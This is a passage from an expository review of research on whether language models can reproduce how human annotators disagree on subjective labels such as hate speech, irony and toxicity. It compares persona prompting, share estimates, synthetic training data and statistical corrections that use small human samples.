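The models with standard instruction tuning were much further from people's answers, while Spectrum Tuning stayed close to the pretrained models. Across the 21 combinations of model and dataset, Spectrum Tuning did better than the pretrained model in 10, about equally well in 10 and worse in one. Much of its benefit therefore comes from avoiding the damage done by standard instruction tuning.

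These scores understate one advantage of Spectrum Tuning over pretrained models, because they count only the probability on valid answers. Pretrained models put only about half of their probability on valid answers, and Spectrum Tuning raised this to over 90%. The tuned models give valid answers far more often, with proportions about as good as the pretrained models'.

Sorensen and colleagues also varied the data and the training method, which helps to show what caused the improvement. The divergences below are averages over all models and datasets:

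| Training | Average divergence |
|---|---|
| None beyond pretraining | 0.083 |
| 3,900 examples that test knowledge or ability | 0.111 |
| 3,900 examples from Spectrum Suite | 0.086 |
| 38,800 examples from Spectrum Suite | 0.069 |
| The same 38,800, with loss on the first answer only | 0.067 |
| The same 38,800, starting from an instruction-tuned model | 0.069 |

When the method and the number of examples were the same, training on varied data produced better proportions than training on data aimed at knowledge and ability. But 3,900 examples were not enough to improve on the pretrained models. This agrees with the survey experiments on the collision ratio, where small training sets could make a model more repetitive.

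The last two rows are encouraging for a developer with ordinary tools. Calculating the loss on only the first answer is close to normal SFT, and a model trained this way matched people's proportions equally well. Starting from an instruction-tuned model worked too, so a model can still learn proportions after standard instruction tuning.

Spectrum Tuning also increased coverage on 22 open-ended tasks whose answers a program could check. Given only a description, the trained models averaged 36.7 distinct valid answers out of 100, compared with 11.7 for instruction-tuned models and 5.8 for pretrained ones. Human raters judged Gemma's answers to two sets of 100 chat requests. Spectrum Tuning produced the most distinct valid answers on one set but did no better than the pretrained model on the other. The trained model often ignored exact requirements, such as a limit of five words.

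On general ability tests, the trained models did about as well as the pretrained models and worse than the instruction-tuned ones. Sorensen and colleagues hope to combine the strengths of both kinds of model, but acknowledge that giving the best single answer and reproducing a range of answers may conflict so much that each needs its own model.

The opinion tests used fixed answer options, so they show that a model can learn how many people agree with a statement, but not whether it can learn how often people give each reason for agreeing. Sorensen and colleagues also did not test whether a model could learn the same proportions if model-written answers replaced the human ones in Spectrum Suite.

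## Can simulated annotators reproduce human disagreement?

Spectrum Tuning taught models how people's answers are distributed, using data that came mostly from people. For subjective labelling, the proposal would replace human annotators with a model and count its opinions as the votes of simulated annotators. They would have to disagree about the same posts as people do, and by about as much.

Whether a model can reproduce human disagreement depends partly on what the developer asks it to predict. The developer can ask for the label that a described person would give (a persona label), the proportion of people who would choose a label (a share estimate), or only the majority label. Three of five readers called post B hateful, so the correct answers are the five readers' individual labels, 0.6 and "hateful", respectively. If all five personas answer "hateful", the model has the majority label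 right but misses the two readers who disagreed. A model can also estimate the share correctly without being able to predict which readers disagreed.

### Personas that agree too much

The closest test of persona labels as training data is *The Impact of Annotator Personas on LLM Behavior Across the Perspectivism Spectrum* (Sarumi, Welch and colleagues, 2025), in which Meta's Llama 2 13B relabelled two datasets. The first contains 1,120 tweets about Brexit and immigration. Six people had labelled every tweet for hate speech: three first- or second-generation Muslim immigrants to the UK and three researchers with a Western background. The second, ConvAbuse, contains about 4,000 conversations between users and chatbots. Eight gender studies experts had labelled it for abuse, with about three labels per conversation.

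The model labelled every tweet as six personas, such as "Male Muslim Migrant", and every conversation as eight, such as "Olivia, a female and white british person". In a second version, the prompts described groups instead of individuals. Sarumi and colleagues repeated the labelling at five temperatures and measured agreement by Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance).

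An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Posts A, B and C from the earlier example received ten "hateful" votes and five "not hateful" votes. Two votes drawn at random from all 15 differ 47.6% of the time. Two votes drawn from the same post never differ for A and differ 60% of the time for B and for C, so the average across the three posts is 40%. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.40/0.476, or 0.16.

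| Source of labels | Brexit tweets | ConvAbuse |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| Individual personas, temperature 0 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Individual personas, temperature 0.8 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Group personas, temperature 0 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Group personas, temperature 0.8 | 0.55 | 0.62 |

At every temperature, the personas agreed with each other far more than people did on the Brexit tweets. Sarumi and colleagues say the same of ConvAbuse, but in their own figures alpha falls slightly below the human level at a temperature of 0.8.

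The disagreement that a high temperature adds seems to be mostly noise. Sarumi and colleagues trained classifiers to predict each persona's labels. On ConvAbuse, the score of a classifier that used only the text fell from 85.7 at a temperature of 0.1 to 64.6 at 0.8. If the personas had developed distinct views, a classifier that was also given the persona should have done better, but it scored 63.5.

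The table below gives the classifiers' F1 scores, which balance missed cases against false alarms, out of 100. For the individual personas, Sarumi and colleagues report the best result from temperatures 0 and 0.1. The composite classifier uses information about an annotator but no explicit identifier.

| What the classifier uses | Brexit: human labels | Brexit: persona labels | ConvAbuse: human labels | ConvAbuse: persona labels |
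|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 68.6 | 72.2 | 85.9 | 85.7 |
| Text and composite | 67.6 | 71.8 | 85.8 | 84.6 |
| Text and annotator's identity | 77.6 | 69.4 | 88.5 | 84.4 |
| Text, composite and identity | 77.3 | 71.2 | 88.6 | 84.4 |

Giving a classifier each annotator's identity raised its score on the Brexit tweets by nine points when the labels came from six people, but lowered it by almost three when they came from six personas. The people had individual labelling habits that the classifier could learn, but the personas apparently did not.

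Sarumi and colleagues also tested classifiers trained on persona labels against human labels. On ConvAbuse, the text-only classifier fell from 85.7 to 83.1, and the other three fell by a point or less. The best of the four scored 84.5, compared with 88.6 for the best classifier trained on human labels. The loss is fairly small, but ConvAbuse is an easy case. *Bridging the Gap* (Muscato, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that annotators agreed unanimously on 86% of its conversations, so a classifier can score well without predicting disagreement. The Brexit tweets, with 69% unanimity, would have been a harder test.

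Sarumi and colleagues matched each of the eight human annotators of ConvAbuse to the persona with the most similar labels. Seven matched Olivia and one matched Sophia. They describe these two personas as prototypes that can stand in for several people. A classifier trained on the two personas' labels reached 85.9 on human labels. But no annotator matched Emma, a persona whose prompt differed from Olivia's only in the name. When personas agree this closely, a few labels could decide which one is the best match. On the Brexit tweets, the Muslim migrant persona matched two of the researchers with a Western background.

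Some of the difference between people and personas in the Brexit results may come from the prompt, which asked whether a tweet expressed hate "towards Brexit". The main targets of hate in tweets about immigration are likely to be immigrants. Sarumi and colleagues also did not test a model newer than Llama 2, which was already two years old.

### Large differences of the wrong kind

More detailed personas can produce a lot of disagreement. In *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?*, Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025) gave four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters the 16 Myers–Briggs personality types, each with its official description. The models labelled posts that annotators had called either hateful or merely offensive, two categories that are hard to tell apart. On one dataset, Qwen 2.5 7B labelled 63% of posts differently when its persona changed from ENFP to ESFP, which differ on only one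 of the test's four dimensions. Changing the persona from INTJ to ISTJ, which differ only on that same dimension, changed the labels of 8% of posts.

Yuan and colleagues also asked 293 students and university staff to label 20 posts and report their own personality type. People who identified as "feeling" types generally called more posts hateful than "thinking" types did. In the models, however, the "thinking" and "judging" traits made a "hateful" answer more likely. The personas exaggerated the effect of personality and partly reversed its direction. The human averages are rough, with about 18 people per type, but nothing suggests that people differ by as much as 63%.

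A developer could also try to get more disagreement by using different models. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, a study of annotation from September 2026, compares 12 combinations of models and expert personas. It measures agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance much as alpha does. Different personas in the same model agreed at 0.68 to 0.90, while the same persona in different models agreed at only 0.48 to 0.64. A panel of several models would therefore look more like a human panel on a measure of agreement. But its disagreements would reflect how companies trained their models, and might not occur on the posts that divide people.

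### How much does a description reveal about someone's labels?

However well a model plays a persona, it cannot reproduce a person's labels from a description that contains little information about them. In *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, Hu and Collier (2024) fitted a regression to each of ten datasets of subjective labels to estimate how much of the variation the annotators' recorded characteristics could explain, after accounting for differences between texts. These characteristics always included basic demographics and sometimes attitudes or habits.

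| What people judged | Variation explained by annotators' characteristics |
|---|---|
| Toxicity (largest dataset) | 10.6% |
| Social acceptability (crowdworkers) | 9.7% |
| Irony | 9.1% |
| Offensiveness | 2.9% |
| Politeness | 1.4% |
| Social acceptability (volunteers from 87 countries) | 0.5% |
| US presidential vote in 2012, for comparison | 71.9% |

Differences between texts explained much more of the variation than annotators' characteristics did, and about 25% to 70% remained unexplained by either. Some of the rest will come from annotators' unrecorded beliefs and experiences, and some from careless mistakes. The regression also ignores combinations of characteristics, so a model that used them could in principle do somewhat better.

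Hu and Collier then gave six models the annotators' characteristics and asked them to predict individual labels. The gains from this persona prompting were small and inconsistent. The characteristics could explain about 9% of the variation in irony labels, but adding them to the prompt increased the share explained by the models' predictions by an average of one percentage point. They improved GPT-4's predictions of irony but slightly worsened its predictions of toxicity. Persona prompting helped most with texts on which many annotators disagreed by a small amount. The models are old, but a newer one would face the same limit because the human figures in the table do not depend on the model.

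Persona prompting worked much better on election survey questions whose answers depended heavily on who was answering. On those questions, the best model captured 81% of the variation that a regression trained on the real answers could explain. Persona prompting is therefore more promising for simulating voters than moderators.

Xu and Jurgens warn against assuming that what is true of a group is true of each member. They also cite cases in which background matters a great deal, such as gang-related language, which members of a community label differently from academics. An average over a dataset can hide such cases if few posts involve them.

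### Past labels work better than descriptions

A developer who has some of a person's earlier labels can show those to the model instead. The 2025 edition of Learning with Disagreements, a recurring competition for systems that predict how annotators disagree, let teams try both approaches. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports that 15 teams entered predictions on up to four datasets. Teams could predict the label distribution for each item, each annotator's own label, or both.

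The winning system, Opt-ICL, starts with a language model trained on the data collection used for Spectrum Tuning, fine-tunes it on the competition data, and puts as many of an annotator's earlier labels in the prompt as will fit. Removing these labels made the predictions much worse, while removing demographic information made almost no difference. The runner-up, described in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025), used ten earlier labels per annotator. The top three systems all added up their predictions for individual annotators to get the label distribution.

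Predicting individuals remained hard even for the winners. The largest dataset contained 18,778 short exchanges in nine languages, which 506 people had labelled as ironic or not:

| System | Individual labels wrong | Distance from the label distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Opt-ICL | 28.9% | 0.422 |
| DeMeVa | 30.0% | 0.469 |
| Most common answer every time | 31.6% | 0.518 |
| Random answers | 49.9% | 0.687 |

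Only Opt-ICL predicted individuals' labels significantly better than a rule that always gives the most common label. The distance in the last column adds the errors for "ironic" and "not ironic", so 0.422 means the predicted share of "ironic" labels was off by about 21 percentage points on average. The gains over the simple rule were larger for sarcasm, which people rated from 1 to 6. Opt-ICL's predictions of individual ratings were off by about 0.8 points, compared with 1.2 for the rule.

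Errors were much lower on two smaller datasets, but these results are less informative because the leading systems also used the annotators' written explanations, which can reveal the label. Demographic descriptions of annotators, particularly nationality and ethnicity, did help some smaller fine-tuned models. Leonardelli and colleagues also point out that every annotator in the test had already appeared in the training data. The results therefore don't show how well any system would simulate annotators it had not seen in training, as an imaginary panel requires.

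### Asking for the share directly

If the developer needs only the label distribution, the model does not have to role-play annotators. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) compares 60 setups for estimating that distribution. The setups combine five model sizes (8 to 671 billion parameters), three approaches to reasoning, prompts with and without examples, and two ways of expressing the answer. The five datasets cover hate speech, preferences between chatbot answers, and whether a post expresses positive, negative or ambiguous emotion.

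They used two measures, because a prediction can be good in one respect and bad in another. Let pᵢ be the share of people who give item i a particular label and qᵢ the model's estimate. Disagreement among people is measured by the variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which is greatest at an even split. Variance correlation is the correlation, over all items, between pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) and qᵢ(1 − qᵢ), so a high value means that the model expects disagreement where people disagree. Distributional alignment is the average gap,

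(1/n) Σᵢ |pᵢ − qᵢ|.

Despite its name, a lower value is better. Suppose that 33% of people call one post hateful and 40% call another hateful. Ni and colleagues use the first two predictions below to show how the measures differ, and the third is a further illustration:

| Prediction | First post (people: 0.33) | Second post (people: 0.40) | Variance correlation | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
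| Shares swapped | 0.40 | 0.33 | −1 | 0.07 |
| First share too low | 0.15 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.09 |
| Both shares far too low | 0.03 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.30 |

The swapped prediction has the smallest gap but picks the wrong post as the more disputed one. The last prediction ranks the posts correctly but misses almost all of the disagreement. Variance correlation cannot distinguish a share of 0.2 from one of 0.8, since both have the same variance. Developers need a high correlation if they want to send disputed posts to human moderators, and a small gap if they want to use the shares as training labels.

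Asking the model to state the share of people who would choose a label reproduced disagreement much better than asking for a label ten times and counting the answers. On random samples of posts, stated shares had the higher variance correlation in 95% of comparisons and the smaller gap in 92.5%, but they did better at predicting the majority label in only 28%. Much of this difference arises because the prompt for repeated labels asked for the most likely human label. If a model predicts that 60% of people would call a post hateful, "hateful" is the correct answer all ten times, and the count comes out as 100%.

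Muscato and colleagues had less success with stated shares. They asked four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters for label distributions and got the same few answers again and again, such as 0.9 and 0.1. When they asked for a list of individual votes, the models tended to make every vote the same. For comparison, they also asked for the majority label and used the probability that the model gave each possible answer as its distribution. The scores are cross-entropies, where lower is better, for the best model without examples:

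| Dataset | Items with unanimous labels | Probabilities of the majority label | Stated distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvAbuse | 86% | 0.23 | 0.42 |
| Brexit tweets | 69% | 0.35 | 0.52 |
| Tweets on Covid-19, the 2020 US election and Black Lives Matter | 42% | 0.35 | 0.32 |

The stated distribution did clearly worse on the two datasets where people mostly agreed and slightly better on the one where they often disagreed. This may partly explain the conflict with Ni and colleagues' results, because when most labels are unanimous, a confident guess at the majority label is already close to the true distribution. The models were also small and already dated.

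High agreement with the majority label doesn't necessarily show that a model can tell hateful tweets from others. One of these models agreed with the majority on 89% of the Brexit tweets, but its F1 score, averaged over the two labels, was 47. It would get the same scores by labelling every tweet "not hateful".

### Do reasoning models do worse?

Many recent models learn to reason through reinforcement learning on problems with verifiable answers, such as mathematics and code. Ni and colleagues compared such models, from the DeepSeek-R1 family, with chat models built on the same base models. The chat models answered both directly and after step-by-step reasoning.

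On random samples, the results were mixed. The reasoning models had the smaller gap in 62% of comparisons but were worse at predicting the majority. Ni and colleagues also built a subset of 200 posts per dataset on which at least a third of the annotators had dissented. There, the reasoning models won only 18% of comparisons. The averages over the five datasets and all model sizes give a more detailed picture, with lower numbers being better:

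| Approach, on the most disputed posts | Average gap, no examples | Average gap, five examples |
|---|---|---|
| Chat model, direct answer | 0.260 | 0.243 |
| Chat model, step-by-step reasoning | 0.211 | 0.238 |
| Reasoning model | 0.246 | 0.264 |

Without examples, the reasoning models did slightly better than chat models that answered directly, but clearly worse than chat models that reasoned first. So reasoning itself does not seem to explain the reasoning models' weaker results. Ni and colleagues read 40 cases in which DeepSeek's reasoning and chat models gave different answers. In 85% of them, the reasoning model focused on the annotation guidelines and assumed that everyone would apply them the same way, while the chat model considered people with different backgrounds. Training on problems with one right answer may encourage the reasoning model's approach. Making the reasoning models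 think longer rarely helped.

All of these averages are poor. The subset includes only posts whose true share lies between one third and two thirds, so always answering 0.5 would be off by at most 0.167. A developer could not know in advance which posts to treat this way, but the comparison shows that the models often predicted a lopsided vote on posts that divided people almost evenly. Larger models predicted the majority better in 87% of comparisons, but had a smaller gap on the disputed posts in only 57%.

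Whether examples helped depended on the dataset. Annotators had agreed on four of the five example posts and disagreed on the other. For hate speech, the examples increased the variance correlation in 80% of comparisons. For preferences between chatbot answers, they widened the gap every time, and for ambiguous emotions they usually made results worse too. Ni and colleagues could not explain the difference, so a developer would have to test examples on each new task.

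### Groups may be easier than individuals

Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Fallback to Frontline* that good estimates for groups are still possible even though personas fail to predict individuals. An individual's label depends on many things that a description omits, but their effects partly cancel out in a group's average, so the average is easier to predict.

One study tested this on 120 online comments. At least 50 women, 50 men and 50 non-binary people in the United States had said whether they found each comment toxic, and the share of each group who said yes served as the right answer. Models and a separate set of people then estimated what percentage of each group would find the comment toxic. On average, a single estimate from a GPT model was closer to the right answer than a single person's, even when that person belonged to the group.

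A model's estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five labels from group members. This is useful when the alternative is one or two labels, but it is not a high standard. If 60% of a group would call a comment toxic, the average of four people's votes has an expected squared error of 0.6 × 0.4 / 4, or 0.06. That is a typical error of about 24 percentage points.

Amin and colleagues express the error of an average of k estimates as

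expected squared error = μ² + γV + (1 − γ)V/k,

where μ is the average bias, V is the variance of a single estimate around that bias, and γ is the correlation between the errors of different estimates. Only the last term shrinks as k grows. A model's answers hardly vary, so V is small and a single estimate does well, but asking the model again leaves the bias in place. Votes from randomly chosen group members have no bias as estimates of the group's share, so enough of them will always overtake the model. Mixing models from different families reduced the error a little, though the mixture was often worse than the best single model.

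For yes-or-no labels, the group's average gives the whole label distribution, so these results are directly relevant to posts like B. With more than two labels, a united group and one split between extremes can have the same average. Amin and colleagues tested only toxicity and the safety of chatbot conversations, and caution against applying the result to moral or political questions.

The models also did worse for some groups than for others. On a dataset of safety judgements, the error of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B grew as the description of a group became more specific, and was generally larger for less common racial groups. People were better than most of the models at predicting which comments men and non-binary people would differ on. A model may therefore estimate the views of women in general fairly well but fail for small groups, even though perspectivism is meant to preserve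 their dissent.

Amin and colleagues independently found that turning on a model's reasoning mode often made its estimates less accurate, particularly for non-binary people. The reasoning tended to shift from how many people would find a comment toxic to whether the comment met a definition of toxicity. Ni and colleagues observed a similar fixation on guidelines.

### Whose views do the labels favour?

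Most developers still ask a model for one label per post, and a single label could match some groups' views more often than others'. In *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025) looked for this pattern in GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash. They collected about 75,000 labels for toxicity, offensiveness and politeness on four datasets, using three wordings of each prompt. They estimated whether an annotator's gender, race or education affected the chance that a model's label would match the annotator's.

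The effects were small and had no consistent direction. The estimated probability that a model agreed more with one group than another ranged from 0.46 to 0.55, where 0.5 means no preference. The models agreed more with white annotators on offensiveness and politeness, but more with non-white annotators on one of the toxicity datasets. Since all three models usually agreed more with the same group on a given dataset, Brown and colleagues suspect that the data or the choice of annotators caused the differences. They conclude that under-representation of particular groups is not a substantial concern.

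That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. Three of the four datasets also appear in Hu and Collier's analysis, where annotators' characteristics explained between 1.4% and 2.9% of the variation in labels. If groups barely differ on average, a model can hardly agree much more with one than with another. Brown and colleagues also combined all non-white annotators into one group and all annotators who were not men into another, which could hide differences within each group. All the texts were in English.

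Disagreement among the annotators was by far the best predictor of whether a model agreed with any one of them. This is partly arithmetic, since a single label can match all five readers on post A but at most three on post B. A model can therefore treat demographic groups evenly and still leave out the dissenters on every disputed post.

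## How much human data is still needed?

Simulated annotators miss much of the disagreement on disputed posts, so a developer still needs some data from people. The amount depends on whether people write the texts, label them, or only check a model's labels.

### Subjective tasks lose the most

The cheapest option is to have a model write both the texts and the labels. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2023) tried this with GPT-3.5 on ten tasks in *Synthetic Data Generation with Large Language Models for Text Classification*. For example, to get film reviews, they told the model to imagine being a reviewer on IMDB and write a positive or a negative review. They then trained small classifiers on either the generated texts or the same number of real ones, and tested them on real texts.

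To rank the tasks by subjectivity, 54 crowdworkers compared them in pairs and said which was more objective. Other crowdworkers labelled a sample of texts from each task, and the last column below gives their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha). The other columns give F1 scores for RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, with the change from real texts in brackets.

| Task | Real texts | Synthetic, no real examples in the prompt | Synthetic, real examples in the prompt | Agreement |
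|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 94.6 | 88.6 (−6.0) | 92.9 (−1.7) | 0.51 |
| Film reviews | 89.0 | 81.2 (−7.8) | 82.4 (−6.6) | 0.19 |
| Spam messages | 97.3 | 93.5 (−3.8) | 94.0 (−3.3) | 0.27 |
| Emotions on Reddit | 91.3 | 77.9 (−13.4) | 87.5 (−3.8) | 0.30 |
| Irony in tweets | 74.0 | 57.8 (−16.2) | 83.3 (+9.3) | 0.03 |
| Sarcasm in headlines | 91.8 | 54.3 (−37.5) | 61.5 (−30.3) | 0.01 |
| Humour | 96.7 | 54.9 (−41.8) | 84.0 (−12.7) | 0.06 |

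Synthetic texts did much less harm on the first three tasks, which crowdworkers ranked as less subjective than the last four. Real examples in the prompt cut the average loss over all ten tasks from 17 points to just over 7. (The paper gives 6.7, but one of the differences it prints is wrong.) The examples came from a tenth of the real training data, so this version still needed some human data.

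Irony was the exception, in that synthetic tweets generated with real examples in the prompt were better training data than real tweets. Li and colleagues suggest that language models are suited to writing ironic tweets because the task is creative and has few formal constraints. Irony also had the lowest score with real data, so it had the most room for improvement.

The humour result is hard to interpret. A classifier trained on real texts scored 96.7, although crowdworkers agreed on the labels barely more often than chance. The labels probably depend on something other than readers' sense of humour, such as where each text came from. The sarcasm task similarly uses headlines from selected news sources. Some of the loss may therefore have come from GPT-3.5's failure to imitate those sources, not from a lack of varied viewpoints.

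Li and colleagues also compared texts within each task. In eight of the ten tasks, classifiers trained on synthetic data did better on texts that annotators agreed about. Classifiers trained on real data usually showed the same pattern, but more weakly.

*Better as Generators Than Classifiers* (Pecher, Cegin and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the first few human examples are the easiest to replace. In the study, Llama 3 70B wrote training examples in 11 languages, mainly for recognising sentiment, topics and requests to a virtual assistant. Small models trained on as few as 50 of these examples did better on average than Llama when it classified the texts itself. When examples were very scarce, synthetic ones worked about as well as human-labelled ones. As the training sets grew, the gains from synthetic data levelled off sooner than those from human-labelled data, which Pecher and colleagues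 attribute to the lower diversity of synthetic data. They did not rank the tasks by subjectivity, so they did not repeat the 2023 test.

### What the same money buys

These comparisons use equal numbers of examples, but developers have limited budgets and human examples cost more. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) compared human and synthetic preference data at equal cost. For each synthetic example, one model wrote a conversation with two possible answers and another picked the better answer. The researchers estimated that a human example costs $1.30 and a synthetic one about one cent. At those prices, $1,000 buys 769 human examples or about 98,000 synthetic ones.

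Researchers trained three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on human data and, separately, on synthetic data. A model judge compared the models' answers with reference answers. At every budget up to $1,000, synthetic data did at least as well as human data, but most of its benefit came from the first few hundred dollars. On helpfulness, human data beat the best synthetic result for two of the three models, but only with a budget of $13,000. On summaries, human data never matched the best synthetic result.

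In one case, training on 230 human examples lowered Qwen 2.5 7B's win rate on summaries from 41% to 20%, and it took about 6,000 examples to recover the loss. Similarly, in survey experiments by Skobelev and colleagues, small sets of people's answers could make a model more repetitive.

The results favour synthetic data when the goal is one good answer. They are weak evidence about opinions, because the judge scored each answer separately and nobody measured the range of views.

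Researchers disagree about whether mixing human and synthetic data helps. Banerjee and colleagues split a $13,000 budget between the two, and nearly every mixture did worse than the better source alone. But *Augmenting Human-Annotated Training Data with Large Language Model Generation and Distillation* (2025) reports that a classifier for open-ended responses in educational assessment did best with 80% synthetic and 20% human data. The proportions do not explain the conflict, since Banerjee and colleagues' helpfulness mixtures ranged from about 13% to 44% human examples. The results may differ because one study trained a classifier and the other a chatbot.

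### People choose the labels, a model explains them

Another way to save money is to have people choose the labels while a model writes the reasons. In *A Rose by Any Other Name*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2024) tested this on natural language inference, in which annotators decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. For each of 341 sentence pairs, they tried to estimate how the labels from 100 crowdworkers were distributed. They also had labels and written explanations from four experts for the same pairs.

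They gave a language model each pair with a few explanations and used its probabilities for the three labels as the estimate. In one version, the experts wrote the explanations. In another, the model wrote explanations for the labels the experts had chosen. If three experts chose "implies" and one chose "neither", the model was given three of its own explanations for "implies" and one for "neither". In a version with no human input, it was given one of its own explanations for each of the three labels.

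The distance below is the share of votes that would have to change for the estimate to match the crowdworkers' votes, so lower is better. The correlation measures how closely the estimates follow those votes across all the pairs, so higher is better.

| What the model sees | Llama 3 70B, distance | Llama 3 70B, correlation | GPT-4o, distance | GPT-4o, correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences only | 0.284 | 0.689 | 0.289 | 0.703 |
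| Experts' labels and explanations | 0.269 | 0.771 | 0.223 | 0.769 |
| Experts' labels, model's explanations | 0.266 | 0.760 | 0.226 | 0.761 |
| Model's explanations for every label | 0.310 | 0.744 | 0.275 | 0.752 |

Explanations written by the model worked about as well as the experts' own, as long as the experts supplied the labels. The distance between the four experts' votes alone and the crowdworkers' votes was 0.296. Combining a few human labels with GPT-4o gave a clearly better estimate than either did alone.

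The labels matter because they indicate what proportion of people chose each answer. Without them, the model gets one argument for each answer, however lopsided the real vote is. Giving Llama explanations without labels made its distance worse than giving it no explanations.

The content of the explanations also mattered, since the estimates became much worse when Chen and colleagues substituted explanations of the same label from unrelated pairs. But discarding explanations that one annotator disliked did not help. Of the 1,581 explanations the annotator checked, the rejected ones worked slightly better than the approved ones, and Chen and colleagues suggest that they were more varied. The differences were small and reflect one person's taste, but they are a reason to be careful with quality filters.

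Chen and colleagues tested only inference between sentences, where much of the disagreement comes from how people read the words. Their results don't show whether a model can explain a dissenting vote on hate speech equally well, since the reason may lie in the annotator's values or experience.

### Correcting a model's labels

Sometimes a developer only needs to know how common a judgement is, for example to set the proportions in a training set. A small human sample can then correct a large number of model labels. In the basic method, prediction-powered inference (PPI), a model labels all N posts and people label a random sample of n of them. The corrected estimate is

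θ̂ = (1/N) Σᵢ mᵢ + (1/n) Σⱼ (hⱼ − mⱼ),

where m is the model's label and h is a person's label, each 1 for "offensive" and 0 for "not offensive". The first sum covers all the posts, and the second covers only the sample. The second term measures the model's average error and adds it back.

Suppose a model labels 10,000 posts, and the developer wants to know what share of them younger and older readers find offensive. Each group labels its own random sample of 200 posts:

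| | Younger readers | Older readers |
|---|---|---|
| Model's share for all 10,000 posts | 30% | 30% |
| People's share for the sample | 35% | 22% |
| Model's share for the same sample | 31% | 32% |
| Corrected estimate | 34% | 20% |
| Sampled posts on which people and the model differ | 20 | 36 |
| Typical error using people's labels alone | 3.4 points | 2.9 points |
| Typical error after correction | 2.2 points | 2.9 points |

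The model gives the same figure for younger and older readers, and the correction produces a separate figure for each group. For younger readers, the model's labels also make the estimate more precise. Without them, the same precision would take about 460 human labels instead of 200. For older readers, the model is wrong so often that its labels don't improve precision, and only more labels from older people would.

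The correction fixes the group's average but not the individual labels. A developer would learn that 20% of posts offend older readers, but not which posts.

The people in the sample also have to judge the posts without seeing the model's answers. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) gave crowdworkers model-suggested labels for subjective tasks. The crowdworkers often adopted the suggestions, which changed the label distribution significantly, but they did not work faster. Models also appeared more accurate when scored against the resulting labels. A correction based on such labels would miss part of the model's error.

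### Asking the groups that the model gets wrong

It may make sense to collect more human labels from the groups for which the model's labels are less useful. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić, 2026) presents a method for doing this. Given a budget of 200 human labels, the method collects the first 100 at random, then trains a small model to predict the language model's error from annotators' characteristics, such as age and gender. It collects the remaining labels in three batches, favouring annotators for whom it predicts larger errors, and updates the predictions after each batch.

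This would skew the results if every label counted equally, so the method weights each one by the inverse of its chance of selection. A label twice as likely to be selected counts half as much.

Mehrotra and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 human ratings of how offensive Reddit comments were, with GPT-5.2 as the language model. These are the average errors for each age group, in percentage points:

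| Method | 18–34 | 35–49 | 50 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with personas | 13.1 | 17.5 | 28.4 |
| GPT-5.2 with labelled examples | 8.0 | 10.1 | 24.5 |
| Correction with a random human sample | 2.4 | 3.6 | 5.6 |
| Correction with the targeted sample | 7.3 | 5.6 | 5.2 |

Nearly all the improvement came from having a human sample. Targeting reduced the error for people aged 50 and over by only 0.4 points and raised it by almost 5 points for the youngest group. On a second task, rating the politeness of emails, targeting reduced the oldest group's error from 13.6 to 11.2 points but again raised the average error over all groups. Mehrotra and colleagues present the method as a way to help the groups that models represent worst, not as a better choice for every purpose. Their baselines do not include the 200 human labels alone, so it is unclear how much GPT-5.2 contributed.

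Targeting can work only if the model's error differs between groups. Mehrotra and colleagues checked three more datasets, including the Brexit tweets, and found no significant differences after correcting for multiple tests. They tried the method only on the sarcasm ratings, the dataset with the largest gap. It collected 38% more labels from Black annotators, for whom the model was least accurate, but reduced the model's error for them only from 8.7 to 8.2 points.

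The paper gives conflicting advice about labelling budgets. Its main text recommends targeting when people label at least 20% of the data, because the method needs enough labels to learn where the errors are. An appendix describes targeting's advantage as largest when the budget is small. It is safer to collect the random labels first and target the rest only if the random ones show a clear gap between groups.

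### Can the model take an annotator's place?

Before replacing any annotators, a developer can test whether a model would be an acceptable substitute for one of them. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, November 2026) presents such a test. It requires at least three human labels per item, but different people can label different items.

The test repeatedly draws a random sample of items, picks three human labels for each, and calculates their agreement, R_h. It then replaces one of the three labels with the model's and calculates the new agreement, R_m. The model passes if

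R_m − R_h + 0.1 × (1 − R_h) > 0

in about 95% of the samples. The last part of the formula is a margin that allows a small loss of agreement. If people's alpha is 0.40, the margin is 0.06, so the mixed panel's alpha has to stay above 0.34. The margin is wider for tasks on which people disagree more.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With step-by-step reasoning, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset. Taking the best of up to five prompting methods raised this to 95, though trying several methods also gives a model more chances to pass by luck. Whether a model passed depended most on the task. Every text model passed on star ratings for restaurants, but none passed on the severity of hate speech or the persuasiveness of arguments. About 100 items were often enough to decide whether a model passed, which means at least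 300 human labels.

The test measures whether a model preserves annotators' shared judgement, so it can penalise a model for representing a minority. Omar and colleagues simulated panels in which a larger and a smaller group held different views. A model that ignored the smaller group usually passed, whereas one that followed it rarely did when the larger group dominated, even if it made fewer mistakes than the people did.

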